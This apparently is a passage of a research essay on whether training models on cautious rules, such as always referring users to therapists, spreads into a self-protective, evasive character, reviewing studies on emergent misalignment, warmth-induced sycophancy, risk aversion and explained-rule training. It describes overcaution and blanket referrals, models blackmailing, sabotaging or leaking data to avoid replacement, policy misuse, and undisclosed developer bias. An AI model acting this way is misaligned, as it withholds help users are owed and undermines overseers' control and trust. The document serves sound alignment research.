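It doesn't follow that adding refusals would also damage a model's character. If training away from refusal made models less caring, simple reversal would suggest that training toward refusal makes them more caring, which is the opposite of what Askell and colleagues fear. A model might become colder if it refuses either too little or too much, but the study only has data on models trained to refuse less.

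Training toward refusal and training away from it also use different kinds of examples. A helpful-only model learns from answers that help someone do harm, which could affect its character for the same reason that reckless medical advice does. Refusals contain nothing comparable. The study's control replaced both the requests and the answers, so it can't show whether the harmful content or the change in refusals was responsible. For a stricter control, researchers could keep the harmful requests and train a second model to refuse them all. They could also use that model to directly test the effect of added refusals, at least justified ones. To test overcaution, they would need a third model, trained to refuse harmless requests.

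Some findings suggest that refusal is fairly shallow. After giving a harmful answer, several of the helpful-only models expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate when the user asked about it. One reader took this as a sign that refusing is mostly a surface habit, and agreed when one of the researchers asked whether this meant that a model's sense of ethics lies deeper than its refusals. If so, a developer could add many refusals without changing the model's ethics, just as training removed refusals from these models without removing all of their ethics.

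The effect of added refusals would also depend on what they convey. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified how the models refused. A refusal can cite the model's inability, its developer's policy or the wrongness of the request, or give no reason. Most models mainly cited the wrongness of the request, and many refusals offered a safer alternative but little sympathy. Refusing in this way is reasonable when someone wants to build a bomb. If a company used refusals in the same style to train a model not to discuss rental deposits, they would imply a character that scolds people rather than one that fears blame. A test that looked only for excuses and hidden mistakes would miss that change, so researchers should also check whether the model has become quicker to judge people who ask ordinary questions.

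## Why overcaution may generalize differently from bad behavior

Nearly all the evidence on how narrow training affects a model's broader behavior comes from training models to do something bad. This evidence is relevant to defensive rules only if overcaution generalizes similarly. There are several reasons to doubt that it does, but most have a good reply, so they make harmful side effects from cautious training less likely without ruling them out.

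### Ease of learning

Dietz guessed that a model learns whatever most easily satisfies its training, and that a broad idea is often easier to learn than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tested this for harmful data. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, could learn to be bad in general, or it could learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution. To get the narrow one, the researchers added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With a typical penalty of this kind, the total loss is

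$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the bad advice, $x$ runs over prompts on other subjects, $y$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the model's predictions on those other prompts haven't changed at all. A model can learn the narrow solution this way, so narrow misalignment is possible even though it doesn't arise by default.

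The researchers then compared the two solutions. The general one was more efficient (it reached a lower loss) and more stable (small disturbances damaged it less). Training moves the weights toward a lower loss in noisy steps, so a model is unlikely to settle on a solution that fits worse and breaks easily. General misalignment also had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text, which suggests that the model could already represent it before fine-tuning.

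In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

If emergent misalignment happens because broad misbehavior is easier to learn than narrow misbehavior, overcaution might spread less because it is easier to learn narrowly. A frank person who recommends counselors is a more ordinary character than an adviser who is reckless about medicine but decent about everything else, so a rule to recommend therapists should be easier to keep narrow. Overcaution might also spread less if "self-protective functionary" were a less familiar pattern to the model than "villain", but this argument is weak because human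 writing is full of liability notices, form letters and officials who won't commit themselves.

However, a mild fault can spread more easily than a dangerous one. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to flatter users who asked legal questions, the models flattered users about as often on other subjects, such as medicine and sports. Restricting the training to the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to flattery. Flattery may spread so readily because it suits any subject, as hedging does. This is a reason to expect caution to spread, but it is little evidence of whether the model would also start to hide its mistakes.

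It is also unclear how general the "general solution" is. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment, but Li and colleagues found that this convergence depends on the data's format. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77 (where 1 means identical), compared with -0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned.

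Li and colleagues also rewrote some datasets from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, and the same content caused more misalignment as advice than as code. Referrals are a form of advice, so this result suggests that training on them could readily affect a model's answers to ordinary questions.

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the comparison of narrow and general solutions on the therapist rule. They would train one model on the referrals alone and another on the referrals with a KL penalty on every other subject. If the second model fitted the referrals just as well and was just as stable, training would put little pressure on the model to change more broadly. A company could also use the penalty as a precaution. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*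 tests the penalty and three other training changes that companies selling fine-tuning could use to prevent broad misalignment.

### Familiar answers

Language models already refer most people who ask about their mental health, so another example of a referral should teach a model very little. The mathematics of fine-tuning supports this. If a model gives the next token in an example a probability of $p$, a training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to

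$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p,$$

where $z$ is the score that the model converts into a probability. If the model would have referred the widow who can't sleep with a probability of 0.9, her example pushes with a strength of only 0.1. Bad medical advice and crude jokes are much less probable to begin with, so they push harder.

The weakness of this argument is that a rule containing the word "always" matters most in unusual cases, since a model with good judgment would have made the referral in ordinary cases anyway. If the original model would have referred the man with the dead dog with a probability of only 0.02, his example pushes with a strength of 0.98, almost ten times as hard as the widow's. If 50 of 1,000 training conversations are like his and the rest are like hers, those 50 make up only 5% of the data but supply about a third of the total push at the start of training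 (49 of 144 units). According to the two-adviser example, they also imply the most about the assistant's character.

This is a simplification because it treats a referral as a single token, and the update from each example changes as the model learns. The size of an update also doesn't determine its direction. The model assigned lower probability to the crude answers rewritten in spiritual language than to the originals, but training on the rewritten answers caused less misalignment.

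Zhang and colleagues briefly mention a result suggesting that training on unfamiliar answers can change a model's broader behavior even when the answers are good. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers were presumably sound, but people on a forum don't write like a chat assistant, and they can be terse or impatient. If this result holds up, the experiments with correct advice understated how easily a model's usual manner is disturbed, because GPT-4o had written those correct answers itself.

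Developers can use the same mathematics to find the risky examples before training. They could calculate the probability the original model assigns to each referral, then have someone read the least probable ones. Some will be misfires, like the dead dog example, and the developer can remove or rewrite them. Others will be necessary corrections, such as referrals for emergencies the original model had missed, so a reviewer still has to judge each one.

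### Roles and beliefs

Emergent misalignment may also change a model more deeply than a new speaking style does. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied whether a model that plays a character comes to represent that character's beliefs as true. They used 10 historical figures, including Darwin, and 5 generic characters from similar periods. For each, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and false statements on the same topics the person would have rejected.

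They measured belief with a truthfulness probe and put its raw scores $r$ on a common scale,

$$s = \frac{r - \bar{r}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{r}_{\text{true}} - \bar{r}_{\text{false}}},$$

so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. They also had the model assert each claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded how often it stood its ground.

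Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a character changed what it said far more than what it represented as true. The model gave its identity as the character's 98% of the time, but its representation of the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 toward true, and it defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. By contrast, in a version of the model with emergent misalignment, the representation of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The gap remained when the role-playing models were trained on as many examples as the misaligned models were.

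A more thorough method gave results in between. The researchers wrote a short constitution for each character, trained the model to prefer answers that fit the constitution, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. The model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own, and the beliefs moved 0.124 toward true. The 0.124 appears to come from layer 30, while the 0.28 comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the character's beliefs moved 0.201 further toward true than the matched falsehoods did. The gap between thorough character training and emergent misalignment may therefore be smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

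Li and colleagues have separate evidence that emergent misalignment is not just role-play. The fine-tuned models' behavior was linked to distance from the harmful data, but the behavior of an ordinary model prompted to be evil was not.

Cautious training doesn't closely resemble light role-play, because nobody gives the model a name, a period or a part to play. The referrals are in the assistant's own voice, as reckless medical advice is. Anthropic also trains Claude with a constitution that describes its character, which is more like the thorough method. But a suitable referral states nothing false, so there is no obvious reason for it to change what the model represents as true. This is only limited reassurance, because a model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on insecure code showed the same shift on statements about atrocities, although code makes no claims about history.

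A truthfulness probe may also be the wrong tool, because a model could develop a motive to protect itself and become evasive without changing any of its beliefs about the world. Researchers could test instead for beliefs that a defensive professional would hold. For example, they could compare the false statement that anyone who explains tenancy law to a friend is liable if the friend loses in court with a matched false statement, such as that landlords must repaint every year. If referral training made the model treat only the first as more likely to be true, it would have learned a defensive belief as well as a habit of referring people elsewhere.

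### Dose and mixture

Most experiments on bad behavior use a few thousand examples or fewer, all of the same kind. Companies teach cautious rules as a small part of a much larger and more varied training process. The other examples should dilute any bad effect, particularly since a small number of good examples can reverse much of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

More training could also make the effect larger. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid large gambles. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the character description. The two Gemma models barely changed during the first few million tokens of training and then changed sharply. If a small experiment on defensive rules stopped before such a point, researchers could wrongly conclude that the rules have no side effects.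 Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a lower loss on harmful training data usually went with greater broad misalignment.

A company that wants a rule to hold without exception has to train the model strongly on it. Mukherjee and colleagues found a line relating a behavior's rate inside the training subject to its rate outside it. Suppose a referral habit follows a similar line, with an invented slope of 0.5 and intercept of -1 on a probit scale. If the model refers people in half of the conversations covered by the rule, it will do so in about 16% of other conversations. Raising the first rate to 99% raises the second to about 56%. Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and low-rank adapters, barely changed the slopes for unsafe advice. If caution behaves similarly, demanding near-perfect compliance could make a rule spread to conversations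 it wasn't meant to cover.

Mixing cautious rules with other training could weaken or strengthen their effect on the model's character. A model that learns the therapist rule may also see thousands of frank, useful answers that suggest a different character. But it may also learn separate defensive rules for law, medicine and money. Each may be harmless on its own and make up only a small share of the data, but together they could suggest that the assistant mainly wants to avoid blame. An experiment on one rule would not show this combined effect. Because of the difference in scale, rates from small experiments may not hold for commercial models, but that difference gives little reason to expect a smaller effect.

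### Less visible harm

Even if overcaution generalized as broadly as bad advice, the result might matter less. Blaming the data for a spreadsheet error is not as bad as recommending a hitman, but people may never notice the false excuse, while they are likely to report the hitman recommendation. Small evasions can also add up when a model works on many tasks without close supervision, because each hidden mistake may affect later work.

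In an interview with Qureshi, Evans gave an example of a subtle fault in commercial models. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic. It didn't do this for Google or OpenAI, and it didn't disclose the bias. Nothing connects this fault to cautious training, but it shows that a model can favor its own developer in answers that look ordinary, which a test for threats or fantasies of power would not catch.

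A clean test result is less informative when the test is bad at detecting the problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some cautious training has made a model self-protective, and a test finds nothing. If the test would detect the change 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%. If it would detect the change only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 28%. Since most existing tests look for malice, the lack of reports of self-protective models is weak evidence that there are none.

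The Oxford Internet Institute raises a similar concern about friendly chatbots. It warns that current safety standards focus on capabilities and high-risk uses, and might overlook personality changes that seem benign. The warning is based on an experiment by its own researchers, one of the few to train a trait in both directions.

### Training a trait in both directions

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 3,667 answers from real conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and factual content, then fine-tuned five models on the results. Afterwards, the models gave wrong answers more often to questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The average increase was 7.43 percentage points. (The abstract mentions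 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four kinds of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6.)

When users also said they were sad, the gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief. These are signs of a change in character, since the training taught the models a tone but also made them less willing to contradict people.

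To train cold models, the researchers rewrote the same answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Training for warmth consistently reduced accuracy, while training for coldness mostly preserved or improved it.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the change. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so the effect on refusals may depend on how hard someone tries to get around them.

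It is hard to say whether overcaution is more like warmth or coldness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth may reduce accuracy because warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation. If so, training a model to have a trait should make it less candid when people with that trait tend to be less candid. People who are cautious to protect themselves probably are less candid, but this is less true of people who are careful because a mistake could hurt someone else. A referral can also be warm in tone while withholding what the person asked for, as with the man who wanted lines for his dog's grave. But the cold models show that a model can have a less pleasant manner without becoming less reliable.

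Attitude to risk is closer to caution. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to consistently choose either risky or safe options. The training examples never labeled the options as risky or safe, but the models could identify the preference they had learned when asked about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained on gambles described its predisposition as "Risk-seeking".

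Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, using risky choices in one case and safe choices in the other. The fine-tuning mostly added the same vector to the model's activations, whatever the prompt. The ten vocabulary entries closest to the vector from safe choices included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". So training on cautious choices can affect how a model describes itself, which is part of what Askell and colleagues predict. But a model can learn to call itself cautious without learning that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

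These experiments compared what the models had learned about risk. They didn't test whether either version became less honest, so they don't show whether the two directions of training had equal side effects. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the internal directions that a model learned from risky choices and from insecure code were almost unrelated, with similarities between -0.27 and 0.19. Steering with one had little effect on how the model described itself in the other area. This suggests that the model represents risk-seeking and a tendency to write insecure code differently, but the researchers didn't train a risk-averse model for comparison.

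The best evidence on side effects of risk aversion comes from Dhoot and colleagues, who trained only in that direction. They wanted a measured caution, which they defined by the utility function $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$ for an amount of $x$ dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of \$100 or nothing at

$$-100\,\ln\!\left(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\right) \approx \$38,$$

so it prefers a certain \$39 to the gamble but prefers the gamble to a certain \$37. The character description even included the phrase "I am risk-averse, not timid". Despite this, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Those questions involved gambles only slightly better or worse than the safe choice, so the errors were small, but they were all on the side of caution.

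The training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones. Power-seeking changed only modestly, and the desire to survive rose in some models and fell in others. For these traits, the researchers compared the trained models with the originals, not with models given an unrelated character, so the training method itself may have caused some of the changes.

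Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, examined 30 models and found that ordinary safety training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty shifted them toward risk aversion. Heavy training of this kind made their investment forecasts so cautious that following them could lead to severe underinvestment. Caution seems to have spread to a subject where nobody asked for it, but the models were trained for all three values at once, so it is hard to attribute this to refusals in particular.

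## Whether giving reasons for a rule changes what it teaches

A company might keep a cautious rule and avoid any side effects by teaching the model why the rule exists. Askell and colleagues take this approach in Claude's constitution. They expect good judgment and a few well-understood rules to generalize better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints", and they use the referral example to illustrate what could go wrong with unexplained rules. In his talk, Joe Carlsmith argued that a model that knows the intention behind an instruction is less likely to apply it rigidly, and that it may come to share the values behind the rule instead of obeying for the sake of obedience.

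In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program published two sets of experiments relevant to this question. One trained models on documents that gave reasons for the rules before fine-tuning, and the other put reasons in the training answers.

### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns to predict machine-written documents that discuss its "Model Spec", the developer's description of how it should behave (Claude's constitution is one example). The model trains on example answers only after this stage.

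Li and colleagues demonstrated the method with conversations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or nothing beyond taste. They wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

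The copies learned different values from identical answers. One preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

A suitable referral is just as ambiguous. The cheese result suggests that what a model has read about its referrals could affect whether it learns concern or self-protection from them.

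Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got less consistent results. They point out that documents about American values could make a model more pro-American with no help from the cheese. To separate the two effects, they calculated

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

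where each $T$ measures how strongly a model shows the value after the kind of training named. Suppose a model scores 0.3 with neither kind of training, 0.4 with cheese alone, 0.5 with documents alone and 0.6 with both. Then $I$ is zero, because the two effects simply add up. A positive $I$ means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese.

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, giving twelve cases. The effect was clearly positive in six, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Their Llama model had an $I$ of 0.16 for American values and -0.04 for affordability. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they ran each condition once, whereas Li and colleagues used four training runs. Still, it seems that documents can change what a model learns from the same answers but don't do so reliably.

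### Rules with reasons and rules with subrules

Li and colleagues then used the method on more serious behavior. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with users, so nothing in it resembled this situation.

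Researchers wrote a spec that explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. Training on documents about the spec, followed by fine-tuning, cut the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on answers that included written reasoning, without the documents, cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of this fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well as it had with the documents.

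The comparison most relevant to defensive rules used three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons and values behind each, and the third instead divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer specs were equal in length, and all three models trained on the same amount of text.

Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

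| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons worked better than subrules, especially in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, subrules produced most of the improvement, so a company can apparently get some of the same benefit by using detailed rules instead of explanations.

Policy misuse partly resembles the self-protective character that Askell and colleagues describe, since an official who uses a rule to protect himself is also using it for a purpose it wasn't meant to serve. But the models in this test misused rules to excuse serious harm. Nobody measured whether they also hid small mistakes or gave people less help than they could have.

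The specs that gave reasons were no more lenient than the one that didn't. The experiment therefore supports explaining rules, but it provides no evidence for relaxing them, which is a separate part of Anthropic's approach.

### Teaching Claude why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials on three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned the model on them. Although this was very close to training on the tests, misconduct fell only to 15%.

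The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt and deleted the instruction before training. Claude still declined to misbehave but discussed its ethical reasons more fully. Training on the best set of these answers cut misconduct to about 3%. The reasons were in the visible reply rather than in a hidden reasoning trace, so a company could add reasons to a referral in the same way.

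In a sample from the plainer set, Claude also gives a reason for refusing to sabotage a competitor, that it would compromise its integrity, so the comparison isn't purely between answers with and without reasons. The best instruction also combined a request for reasons with directions to oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The better answers may have worked partly because they expressed these values, and the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

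The researchers got their most efficient result from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself has no opportunity to misbehave. About 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct to roughly 1%, the same reduction achieved with 85 million tokens modeled on the tests. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in a broader automated assessment.

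The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. The first drafts presumably contained reasons too, since it is hard to advise someone on a dilemma without giving any. So it probably isn't enough to add just any explanation to a cautious answer.

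Kutasov and colleagues print one full example, which they chose at random, and it is a cautious answer. A security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number because it doesn't know the grid and because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should help decide. It then suggests a tiered system, asks what caused an earlier blackout and proposes ways to speed up human approval.

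In effect, this is a referral with reasons and a lot of help. The dataset it came from made Claude behave better, so such answers evidently don't have to damage a model's character. But we can't tell from one example how common they were in the data, and the assessment wasn't designed to detect self-protectiveness.

### When good conduct stays narrow

Thousands of examples of good conduct lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, even in scenarios much like those in the training. This counts against assuming that every narrow rule reshapes a model's character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

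The plain examples may have had little effect because, like suitable referrals, they were familiar to the model. Claude had written them itself and already behaved well in 78% of trials.

A model can also apply a good habit too widely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied both Anthropic methods to its Gemini 3 Flash model and reported better behavior on several safety tests. In an early attempt, the team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

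The team's explanation is that a dataset full of examples of the form "if X, then Y" can teach a model to always do Y. By the same logic, a thousand suitable referrals could teach a model to refer everyone, and its caution would then spread without any change in its motives.

The team had more success with a document that explained how to weigh traits against one another and when not to act on them, although the team didn't test the effect of these explanations separately. A company could similarly include training examples of sad users who need something other than a therapist. Knowing the reason for a rule helps the people or models writing these examples see where the exceptions are.

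### When the answers contradict the reasons

Explanations in documents may lose their effect when a model is later trained on answers that suggest another motive. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

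When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favored the cheaper crew over the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The result was less extreme when they repeated Li and colleagues' misconduct experiment. Replacing 2% of the good answers with bad ones raised Qwen2.5's misconduct rate from 6% to 31%. With the same bad answers but without the documents, the rate was 65%, so the explanations still gave considerable protection.

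A company has a serious problem if it explains its cautious rules well but grades answers badly. Suppose it gives the model documents saying that the model refers people to therapists for their own good, but its graders reward a disclaimer whether or not it helps. The model could learn to write whatever the graders reward and still describe its referrals as a form of care, so asking it why it refers people would not reveal the problem.

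However, the charter is an imperfect stand-in for an explained rule. In the documents, the clerk's main objective is to apply the charter exactly, which is close to obeying a rule because it is a rule. A model might be less likely to abandon a rule that serves a goal it already has.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. Reading documents about the charter raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses but didn't show a clerk applying them. A company that wants a model to understand why it refers people should therefore include worked cases in such documents as well as statements of principle.

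The evidence on whether such effects survive later training is mixed. When reinforcement learning replaced training on example answers, the charter documents raised compliance by 8 points instead of 34. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model similar to o4-mini that was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and their reasons for doing so. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, it behaved no better on realistic tasks than a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

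These studies differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AI systems and deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic used documents about its own model's character and then rewarded harmless behavior. The effects of explanations may last longer when later training is consistent with them.

### Choosing a reason for a referral

The reason a company gives for a rule has to fit the cases in which the model follows it. "A therapist can help with long-lasting sleeplessness" is a good reason to refer the widow. No similar reason supports refusing to give the man the lines for his dog's burial, since reading them wouldn't stop him from seeing a therapist. The company could truthfully tell the model that it wants to avoid complaints, but that would openly teach the motive that worries Askell and colleagues, who contrast Claude with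 an adviser whose caution comes from "fear of liability". Giving a reason therefore doesn't fix a rule that doesn't serve the user, though the company may realize while trying to write one that the rule needs an exception.

Developers also can't rely on the wording of a principle to predict what a model will learn from it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on individual values from Claude's constitution and measured how this affected the models' other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's activations as it applied each value, and reached a correlation of 0.45. So training a model on a rule that sounds caring may not make the model more caring.

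Kim and Kim's experiments showed that reasons attached to a stock refusal may not prevent overcaution either, but the reasons did make the models more resistant to manipulation. Across four tests, manipulation succeeded against Mistral-7B 27% of the time after training on the refusal statement alone and 16% after training on the statement with an explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 25% and 21%.

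The cheese experiment could be adapted to test Anthropic's claim directly. Researchers would write one set of documents in which the assistant refers people because it cares about them, and another in which it does so to protect its developer. They would train a copy of the same model on each set, then fine-tune both copies on identical referrals. If the copy trained on the documents about protecting the developer made more excuses for a spreadsheet error, the reason would have changed what the model learned. To rule out an effect of the documents alone, researchers would also need copies trained on the documents but not the referrals, as in Baines and colleagues' calculation.

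### What bare rules still offer

Much of the evidence for explaining rules comes from people with a stake in the answer. Askell and Christopher Olah, who helped write the constitution, also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, and several of the researchers behind model spec midtraining work at Anthropic. That stake matters less for the midtraining results, because Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got nearly the same misconduct rates. Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments so easily, since Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

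Bare rules also have advantages that these experiments didn't measure. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Askell and colleagues add that rules don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them and can make a model harder to manipulate. If a model refers people only when it judges that this would help them, a user may be able to talk it out of a referral they need. Li and colleagues found that giving models reasons made them less likely to twist their rules, but didn't test whether a persuasive user could exploit those reasons.

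A company can check compliance with "always recommend a therapist" by counting referrals. To check "recommend a therapist when it would help", someone has to judge each conversation, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. Carlsmith acknowledged a related problem, that the public often can't tell from the constitution what Claude will do. He said stricter rules would help somewhat, but warned that forcing a model to follow someone's attempt to systematize human judgment can make it "in effect dumber".

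A company can combine a strict rule with an explanation, as Anthropic tries to do for the few things Claude must never do. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful or when individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Pointing someone to emergency services when their life is at risk is such a case, and a rule requiring it would rarely be wrong because almost any caring adviser would do the same. A rule to refer everyone who mentions grief is just as easy to check, but it would often be wrong, and a missed referral would usually do much less harm.
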